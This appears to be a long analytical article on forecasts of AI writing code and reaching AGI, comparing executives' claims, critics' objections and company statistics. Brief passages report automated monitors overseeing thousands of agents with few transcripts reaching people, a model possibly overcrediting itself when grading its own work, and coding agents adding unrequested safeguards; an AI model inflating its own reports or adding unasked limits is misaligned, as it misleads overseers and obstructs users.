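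Other replies to the post disagreed about the 50% figure. A developer with more than twenty years' experience thought it far too high, and said he had seen code, apparently AI-written, in which three quarters of the entry points for other programs were never used. Another developer said that 50% was plausible and that his own share had probably reached it months earlier. He agreed that comments, tests and excessive error checks inflated AI's line count, sometimes to five times the length of the code that did the job, but he thought this extra code was usually of some use. Neither had inside information about Anthropic, and no data published at the time could show who was right.

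Greenblatt guessed that productivity would rise less than twofold even if AI wrote 90% of the code. He expected the gain to be especially small if staff were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their own product, since some of that use would save no time. An Anthropic employee reportedly told one reader that "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". Another reader imagined ten codebases of equal size, nine of them simple web apps written entirely by AI and the tenth a set of valuable algorithms written mostly by hand. AI would have written about 90% of the code, but people would still be doing nearly all the difficult work.

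Amodei had given a range of dates but no probability, so Greenblatt supplied one to estimate how badly the forecast had missed. He assumed that "three to six months" meant Amodei thought AI was equally likely to reach 90% before or after 4.5 months. That would imply around a 65% chance of reaching it within six months and a 35% chance of taking longer, as it did.

Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and thought that a full forecast of his own would have won him "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One forecaster gains a bit on another by giving twice as much probability to the actual outcome. Greenblatt did not publish his own probabilities, but suppose he had given the forecast a 20% chance of coming true, and so an 80% chance of failing. His gain would have been:

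log2(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ log2(2.29) ≈ 1.2 bits

Someone who had been completely certain that Amodei was wrong would have gained log2(1 / 0.35), or about 1.5 bits, so on Greenblatt's reading this was an ordinary miss. But that result depends on Greenblatt's figure of 65%. Amodei's "I think we'll be there" could also express 90% confidence, which would leave only 10% for the actual outcome. An opponent who gave that outcome 80% would then have gained log2(0.80 / 0.10), or 3 bits.

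Greenblatt was more concerned about what Amodei said afterwards. He thought "absolutely true" was false and that Amodei had taken it back only in passing, and he did not blame journalists for repeating it. He concluded that people should put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, especially when an error would make Anthropic's progress look faster. He did trust specific claims in system cards, the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models, and asked the company to publish the share of its code written by AI with similar care and an explanation of how it was measured. Anthropic published such a figure in June 2026.

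### The case for the forecast

Amodei defended himself early in 2026 in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Of the 90% forecast, he said, "That happened, at least at some places." He named Anthropic and many users of its models. He also called the share of lines "a very weak criterion", and set out a series of harder ones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
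2. AI writes 100% of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up machines, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Employers need 90% fewer software engineers.

He expected the last of these to happen eventually and complained that people had mistaken his forecast of the first for a forecast of the last.

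The March 2025 transcript supports him on that point, since he had said that programmers would still be needed. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told NPR in October that he found it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code, but thought the work would need at least as many people as before. This addresses the objection that Anthropic was still employing engineers, but not Greenblatt's, which was based on counting lines of code. "At least at some places" is also a much weaker claim than the original. Sonwalkar's guess about frontend code suggests that some small web companies may have reached 90% by September 2025, but few people would have thought a forecast about those companies worth reporting.

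In the same interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were making Anthropic perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, roughly when his forecast fell due. If the earlier figure is right, AI may have been writing half of Anthropic's merged code while making the company only 5% faster. That fits Greenblatt's view that the share of lines is a poor guide to productivity, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's reported claim at Dreamforce that teams were about ten times more productive. A team can speed up more than the company as a whole, because model development also depends on computing power and research decisions, but Amodei did not explain enough to account for so large a gap.

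A better defence is that Amodei was right about the direction and that his timing was off by months. According to Anthropic's records and Greenblatt's estimate, AI's share of the company's merged code rose from a few percent to about half in roughly eight months. In October 2025, Krishna's 20% to 30% was still closer to that share than Amodei's 90%, but by May 2026, when Anthropic put AI's share above 80%, Amodei's number was much closer. The comparison is a little unfair to Krishna, who was talking about programming in general, but anyone who used his range to plan for a company like Anthropic would have been badly wrong within about a year.

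Greenblatt praised Amodei for making a forecast that people could check. He worried that criticism like his would teach executives to avoid specific predictions, and promised to go out of his way to praise those who made meaningful short-term ones. He wanted Anthropic to forecast more useful things over the next three to twelve months, such as which engineering tasks AI could do alone or how much faster it would make engineers. His worry is justified, because someone who says only that AI will transform programming can't be proved wrong and tells listeners very little.

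### The twelve-month date

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put a reminder in his calendar in March 2025 because he expected the forecast to look funny a year later. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on 13 March, he wrote instead that AI may well have been generating 90% of the lines of code written that day, and probably more.

Gruber still called Amodei's remarks "facile" because they implied that AI would write the code people had been writing. He thought most of AI's code was for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have made. He suggested that people might be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, with AI adding ten times as many. AI would then write 10 of every 11 lines, or 91%, without replacing any human work.

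Gruber offered no data, but activity on GitHub gives his view some support. Developers recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the site in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 they were recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making as many commits as in 2025 and AI made the rest, AI would account for about 93% of commits. But commits are a poor measure of how much code is written, because a commit may change a single character or add ten thousand lines, and an agent may save its work far more often than a person does. Commit counts also don't measure how much of the new code anyone uses.

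The grades therefore depend on whose code counts, and on which code.

| | 90% by 10 September 2025 ("I think we'll be there") | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 ("we may be") |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code | Missed for merged lines, at about 50% by Greenblatt's estimate; possibly close if every useful script counts | Not reached for merged lines; close if scripts count |
| All code | Missed by a wide margin, with most available figures between 20% and 40% | Not reached in production code, as far as anyone can tell; unknown for all code that anyone generates |

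The twelve-month forecast can't count as a failure in either row, because Amodei said only that it might happen. It was a reasonable possibility to raise about Anthropic. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code, and some of its engineers had stopped writing code by hand. The forecast looks much too early for the whole world's software, since less than a year before, companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce had been reporting that AI wrote about 30% of their code.

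Greenblatt may have been too optimistic as well. In October 2025 he expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, or by about June 2026. The company's figure for May was "more than 80%" of merged lines. Anthropic considers this conservative, so the true share could have been 90% by then, but the company has not claimed so.

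## Statements about AGI in 2025 and the replies to them

In early January 2025, two months before Amodei's forecast about code, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He did not say when OpenAI would finish building it. His claim suggests that no great scientific discovery is still needed, but OpenAI could know how to build AGI and still need many years to do it. The post's only dated forecast was more modest. Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change how much companies produce.

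He was more specific in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published at about the same time, saying that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He also called AGI a sloppy term.

Some readers took Altman's claim in "Reflections" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as a hint that AGI already existed. Fortune (2025) reported that fans had read teasers from OpenAI's employees the same way. Two weeks after "Reflections", Altman told them that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and asked them to cut their expectations "100x".

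At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal when he expected AI to overtake people, which the Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) summarised as "within the next two to three years". He was less definite in the words Windows Central quoted, saying that he did not know whether it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He also changed the standard as he spoke, from AI that is better than humans at almost everything to AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost everything". He expected AI to be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics", only eventually. A system could meet the second standard while the best few people in every field were still ahead of it.

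### Anthropic's three wordings

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic responded to a White House request for ideas about AI policy. In the introduction to its submission, Anthropic (2025) predicted that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which meant by January 2029, the same deadline as Altman's. A page later it gave an earlier date more tentatively, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

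Anthropic's web post summarising the submission said the company expected that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This wording combined the stronger verb with the earlier date and cut most of 2027 from the range. The post attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but in it he wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

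Four days after the submission, Amodei put the chance of AI matching Nobel Prize winners within two to four years at 70% to 80%. Even if he meant two years, or March 2027, that left a 20% to 30% chance that it would take longer than the timeline in the web post.

The difference mattered because Anthropic was asking the government to act on the forecast, and officials would have had more reason to hurry if they read "will emerge" rather than "could emerge". Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, when it expected training a single leading model to need about five gigawatts.

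The submission also described powerful AI a little more modestly than the essay had. It kept Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but its list of properties left out the millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Hassabis, Musk and "The Gentle Singularity"

Demis Hassabis expected AGI later than Amodei did. In March 2025 he told reporters in London that it was about five to ten years away, and in July he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was about a 50% chance of it by 2030. The difference may be partly due to his stricter definition of AGI.

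As Elon Musk's forecasts for 2025 were failing, he made new ones about Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI. In September he wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, and in October he put that chance at 10% and rising. These forecasts were more cautious than his earlier ones, but he soon returned to firmer dates. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. In April 2024 he had predicted the same milestone within one to two years.

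Altman used grander language but gave fewer dates. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is a common term for the period in which AI improves rapidly by helping to improve itself. Neither metaphor comes with a test, so nobody could show that the takeoff had not started.

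The essay gives a short timetable, worded less certainly for later years. Altman wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. Zvi called this a bold prediction in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but had a reservation about the "may". None of the three milestones is AGI, and Altman used that term only once, when he asked how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020.

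Altman's essay makes a narrower claim about self-improvement than some reports suggest. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, wrote that Altman said humanity had passed the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman had called the current situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning that people were using AI tools to do AI research faster. He distinguished this from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, which is their impression rather than a measurement.

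### The change of tone after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman called it a significant step towards AGI and said talking to it was like talking to an expert with a PhD. He also said it lacked something important, the ability to keep learning from what it encountered after release. Many users found GPT-5 a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. Some missed GPT-4o's manner so much that OpenAI brought the older model back within days.

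The day after the launch, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people used too many definitions, and that what mattered was the continuing growth in what models could do. The disappointing launch may have affected his emphasis, but he had made the same complaint to Bloomberg Businessweek in January, when he was confident and OpenAI was doing well. The complaint is fair, since the definitions differ so widely. But it was also convenient for a company that had raised expectations of AGI and whose contract with Microsoft depended on whether it had reached AGI.

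Altman continued to give specific dates. In late October he announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals are easier to check than AGI because they concern one occupation, though OpenAI would still be judging its own system. The same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still spoke of AGI and estimated that it was one to three years away.

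To see whether the expected dates moved, each statement can be converted into calendar years.

| Who, and when | What he expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, "probably" in Trump's term | By January 2029 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything, reported as two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028, perhaps later |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
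| Brockman, October 2025 | AGI in one to three years | October 2026 to October 2028 |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI, possibly within two years | January 2028, perhaps later |
| Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |

At OpenAI, the terms changed more than the dates. Brockman's range ends only a few months before Altman's January deadline, and Altman's date for an automated researcher is well before that deadline. Amodei's dates also held fairly steady. Semafor reported in January 2026 that he thought powerful AI could be two years away, which matches the far end of the range he had given at Davos a year earlier. Hassabis's estimate stayed the same number of years away, so after a year his date had slipped by about a year. Musk's date for AI smarter than any human also slipped, by one to two years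 between April 2024 and January 2026.

In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman was looking past superintelligence and said it was the first time in more than a decade that he had "thought about what is the next thing". Talk of a new milestone can make an industry seem ahead of schedule even if nobody has settled whether it reached the previous one. The predicted dates were less new, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029.

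### What AI researchers thought

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, mostly academics. It was conducted for a report in which a panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics (AAAI, 2025).

The wording covers all current approaches, although many people cite the result as a finding about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It also gives no date, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2028 after one new idea would have answered "unlikely", as would one who thought AGI was impossible. "Scaling up" is vague too. By early 2025 companies were also training models to reason at length before answering, and respondents may have disagreed about whether more of this training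 counted as scaling a current approach.

The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on exaggerated claims, Brooks reported that 36% had answered and warned that they were self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be about 150 to 170 people, of whom roughly 110 to 130 chose one of the two options expressing doubt.

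Academics also have habits that push their forecasts toward caution, the opposite direction from those of company heads. The AAAI report says researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after repeated over-promising led to the "AI winters", periods when funding dried up. It adds that even five years earlier most of them would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with plain English instructions, which had since become ordinary practice. The survey is good evidence that no scientific consensus supported the companies' dates, but weaker evidence that the dates were wrong.

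The reasons for the doubts can be tested more directly. According to The Decoder, the panel found poor long-term planning, no continuous learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. The best-known individual critics focused on the same weaknesses.

### Whether language models are the wrong starting point

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models, according to Fortune (2025). One of his arguments, which he had made in talks since 2023, is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is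 then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 tokens, the chance of success is about 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is about 0.005%, which means long answers should almost always fail.

This argument has not held up well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and it was more accurate on hard problems when it wrote more. The formula fails because it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. In practice a model can notice a wrong step and try again, and a coding agent can find its mistakes by running tests.

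LeCun's other argument compares the amount of data that children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from seeing and acting in it, and he favours "world models" that learn to predict what will happen in a scene. The calculation shows that the physical world is a rich source of data, but not that intelligence requires it. People blind from birth receive far less data by this measure and reason as well as anyone else.

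The argument is strongest against forecasts about robots, so it is a stronger objection to AGI as Hassabis defines it, which includes an athlete's physical intelligence, than to Amodei's powerful AI, which has no body. The word "just" also limits LeCun's remark to scaling alone. Companies added reasoning, tools and practice on tasks to their language models, so LeCun could be right about scaling and Amodei could still be right about the date.

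Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, objected to how language models learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, but needs to learn what would happen. He argued that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it doesn't change anything in the world, and that the model has no way to find out from experience that it was wrong. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that start from human text.

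Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. A system that began with random output would almost never write a program that ran, so it would earn no reward to learn from. A model that has first imitated human programmers succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Results from July 2025 support his argument. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Both companies had used reinforcement learning on top of a language model.

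This weakens Sutton's claim that imitation is a dead end, but part of his objection still holds. The rewards came from exercises that companies had prepared before release, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from whatever it encounters, including situations where nobody can grade its work.

### Missing and unreliable abilities

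Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, gave Patel a longer list of what AI agents lacked in October 2025. Companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy said this would be the decade of agents. He thought an agent could not yet replace an employee or intern because the models were not intelligent enough, did not handle images and sound well enough, could not properly operate a computer, and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and estimated from experience that solving them would take about ten years.

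He supported the list with his experience writing a small program for training a chatbot. Coding agents had been little help because the program was unlike most of the code they were trained on. They kept misinterpreting his design and adding unnecessary safeguards. For the same reason, he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research, which involves a lot of code nobody has written before.

Some items on the list soon looked weaker. OSWorld tests whether a model can do ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet with a mouse and keyboard. When researchers released it in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. Anthropic reported 61% for a model it released a few weeks before Karpathy spoke, and about 73% for another in February 2026, though on a revised version of the test. Karpathy's own habits changed even faster. In January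 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand, with autocomplete, in November and had left about 80% to agents in December, though he still had to watch them for subtle mistakes.

His point about memory has held up better. Altman had named the same gap in GPT-5. Products work around it by having the model save notes and reread them later, which helps with facts and instructions. But an employee who spends six months in a job also gains skills that would be hard to write down. It is still unclear whether notes are a good enough substitute.

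Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs to 2035, so it can't be judged yet. He described his dates as five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at San Francisco parties, but still optimistic by the standards of people who dismissed AI altogether. His dates are also close to those of Hassabis, who runs one of the leading AI companies.

Gary Marcus, the critic who had offered Musk a bet in 2022, saw reliability as the main problem. He has long argued that language models imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably on problems that differ from it. In June 2025 he cited a paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, as strong evidence for this view. The researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes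 at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed by the time there were about ten, even when the researchers told them the method. Marcus noted that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a computer in 1957.

Critics of the paper replied that the models had to write out every move, and sometimes stopped because the list was too long. When asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write a correct one. Marcus thinks this supports his long-held view that neural networks need to work together with conventional programs. He has a good case about the networks alone, but the companies' forecasts are about whole systems, which can write and run programs, so his point does little to weaken those forecasts.

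Reliability remains a problem for those systems too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right. Checking and retrying helps most in programming, where tests reveal many errors, and less in legal or medical work, where a confidently stated mistake may look exactly like a correct answer.

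### Slow adoption

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI might become as important as electricity, but argued that its effects would take decades to arrive. A new method first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until their owners rebuilt them around electric power. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need for evidence slow adoption further.

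On this view, a company could announce AGI without much happening the next day. The objection therefore concerns the predicted effects of AGI rather than the companies' dates for it. Altman had similarly predicted in December 2024 that AGI would matter much less than most people thought.

Defenders of short timelines have two replies. The first is that employers might not need to redesign their workplaces for an AI system that can do everything a remote worker does, because they could give it an existing job, with an email account and a manager. The second is that AI companies can adopt their own tools immediately. If those tools speed up AI research, models could improve quickly even while hospitals and banks are slow to adopt them.

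Anthropic's own use of AI for coding supports both sides. Within months, AI came to write about half of the company's merged code, far faster than factories adopted electric motors. But Amodei estimated in early 2026 that the company as a whole was still only 15% to 20% faster.

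## Companies that say AI writes most or all of their code

Until 2025, most programmers who used AI got a few suggested lines or an answer in a chat window, then pasted the code into a file, ran it and worked out what was wrong themselves. A coding agent such as Claude Code can edit the files, run the program, read the error message and try again on its own, so the programmer can hand over a whole task.

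Anthropic's records show that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work for longer without help. On the hardest tasks, open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the percentages may be too high, but a constant bias would not explain such a large rise.

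In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that AI had written all his code for more than two months, a period that began around when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Nolan quotes him as saying that he had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. Over a ten-hour day, 27 pull requests is one every 22 minutes, which is hard to manage unless the changes are small or several agents work at once. An OpenAI researcher known by the pseudonym roon also said that he no longer wrote code.

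### From an instruction to a merged change

Anthropic's guides for users and descriptions of its tools show how an engineer can produce a change without typing any code.

1. The engineer describes the task in "plan mode", in which Claude reads the relevant code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Anthropic suggests having a second Claude review the plan as a senior engineer would.
2. The engineer corrects the plan, then lets Claude edit files without asking permission for each edit. If the work goes wrong, the engineer returns to planning.
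3. Claude writes the code and runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* product page, it reads the errors, fixes the code and runs the tests again until they pass.
4. Claude opens a pull request, which triggers a larger set of automatic checks called continuous integration. If any of them fail, Claude commits fixes.
5. Other agents review the change. They look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms, and post the remaining problems in order of severity.
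6. A person decides whether to merge the change.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a code review tool in March 2026. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used the tool to 54% afterwards. The tool could not approve changes, because that was "still a human call".

The engineer in this workflow may write several paragraphs of English and no code. She still chooses the task, settles the approach and decides whether the result is good enough. The claim that AI wrote 100% of the code is accurate, but it covers only the third step and the fixes in the fourth.

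### What the companies have disclosed

The table gives the main public figures, with quotation marks around the speaker's own words.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it counts | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" | New code that engineers had reviewed and accepted | None known |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" | Code in Microsoft's repositories, by a spoken estimate | None known |
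| Autumn 2025 | Google, in a later statement | 50% | New code | None known |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, about himself | "100% for two+ months now" | One engineer's code | None known |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, about Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | Unclear | None known |
| January 2026 | roon, an OpenAI researcher, about himself | "100%, I don't write code anymore" | One researcher's code | None known |
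| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% for the company, about 90% for Claude Code | Unclear | None known |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google | 75% | New code that engineers had approved | None known |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Merged lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude | None known |

Google's figures tripled in eighteen months, but they are comparable only if Google counted the same way each time. In 2024 most of AI's contribution was autocomplete, which Google could measure by counting accepted characters. That method doesn't fit an agent that rewrites a whole file, so the later figures need a different one. Pichai's first figure was also only about half the one Google's engineers reported that year, which was 50% of characters.

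Nadella's estimate was for code "written by software" in some of Microsoft's projects. Companies have used programs to generate routine code for decades, so his words may cover more than AI. His figure was also nine months old when Nolan compared it with Cherny's. By September 2026, Hale (2026) carried the headline *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'*. One engineer's opinion doesn't provide a newer figure, but it would be a mistake to use Nadella's to describe Microsoft in late 2026.

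OpenAI has been more reluctant to give a percentage for the whole company. *Research acceleration* (2026), its detailed report on how its researchers use agents, warns that the amount of code generated is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

### Why Anthropic's figures disagree

Anthropic has given the most figures, and they differ by as much as 30 percentage points. Cherny's 100% for himself is the easiest to believe, since he knows whether he typed any code. His "pretty much 100%" for the company is less credible. The spokesperson told Nolan that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, the product Cherny runs, and the rest of Anthropic probably doesn't rely on the tool more than the team that makes it. Cherny may have meant that nearly everyone he worked with had stopped typing code.

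A company's share of AI-written lines can also differ greatly from its share of engineers who have stopped writing code. Suppose five engineers use only AI and merge 5,000 lines each, while another five write everything by hand and merge 1,000 lines each. AI has written 25,000 of the 30,000 lines, or 83%, although half the engineers never use it. Heavy users of agents tend to merge more code, so the share of AI-written lines will usually be higher than the share of engineers who have changed how they work.

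Some of the highest claims are about how often AI assists with code rather than how much of it AI writes. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wrote that on her team "every commit is Claude-assisted" by default, and that she didn't think she had seen an exception in four months. A commit would count even if Claude corrected only one line out of a hundred, so her statement is compatible with almost any share of AI-written lines.

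Press reports added to the confusion because some used Anthropic's figure for merged code and others used its leaders' estimate, which includes scripts. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline, while The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic's June report contains a second statistic that helps to check the figure for merged code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. If Claude's share of merged lines is s, then the amount that Claude did not write, measured against an engineer's whole output in 2024, is:

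lines not written by Claude = 8 × (1 − s)

With s = 0.8, the result is 1.6, meaning engineers would be writing 60% more code by hand than before they had Claude. That makes little sense when many of them say they have stopped typing. If they were writing half as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 94%. The calculation is rough because it combines a typical engineer's output with a company-wide share, but it supports Anthropic's view that its figure is conservative.

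The spokesperson's range in January is therefore consistent with the published figure for May, and the true share in May was probably above 90%. Cherny's company-wide claim was too high for merged code when he made it, though it may have been only a few months early. He also expected most of the industry to "see similar stats in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. Google's 75% in April was well short of 100%, but far closer to it than the figures large software companies had given a year earlier.

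### Writing the code and directing the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude does beyond writing code. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

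Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In roughly another two thirds, Claude did large pieces while people directed it closely. Together, these two groups (AL3 and above) made up more than 90% of the work. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

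Starting from records is better than asking employees for their impressions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed an earlier Anthropic report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. But the index relies on Claude to judge Claude. If an engineer spent an hour talking through a problem with a colleague, that conversation may not appear in any record, and the score would rise if Claude gave itself too much credit for the task. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor key measurements, which would make the index much more useful.

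The word "supervises" can also mean very different amounts of human effort. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time. Automatic monitors checked every action and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, but passed only about 50 on to people. Engineers also watch the agents they start, but with so many running at once, other AI systems have to do much of the routine supervision.

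OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between doing the work and directing it. By mid-August its research organisation was using the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Yet in the previous six months, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. An intervention may be a single sentence, so the help might have taken little time, but someone still had to notice that the agent needed it.

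High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and the company said people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. But it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The comparison is sensible because interns also depend on someone else to choose the problem. Before the announcement, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

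Anthropic has tested whether Claude could take over some of those choices. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened beforehand, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It rated those from Anthropic's best model as of April 2026 better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The test favoured Claude because Anthropic had picked moments when people went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better about 20% of the time.

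These two results give a rough estimate of how often Claude would make better decisions than researchers in general. If p is the share of decisions that researchers get wrong, Claude would make the better choice in about 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases, or 31% when p is one quarter. For Claude to make the better choice half the time, researchers would have to get about 68% of their decisions wrong. So a lab would lose a great deal by handing all such decisions to Claude, but might gain by asking for its opinion when a project is going badly.

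### The Bun port

The strongest example of AI doing a programmer's work comes from Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created Bun and joined Anthropic when the company bought it in December 2025. In 2026 he used Claude to port Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising.

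That is about 48,700 lines a day. To read all of it in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 34 lines a minute without sleeping. So he could have read only part of the code carefully, and had to rely on other evidence that the rest worked.

Bun could give its agents unusually good evidence of whether their code worked. The existing program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to write a specification or settle arguments about features. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and the closely related TypeScript, and they check what the program does when it runs, so the same tests could check the Rust version. An agent could keep working on a file until its results matched. Rust's compiler also gave the agents automatic feedback by rejecting many kinds of memory error before a program could run.

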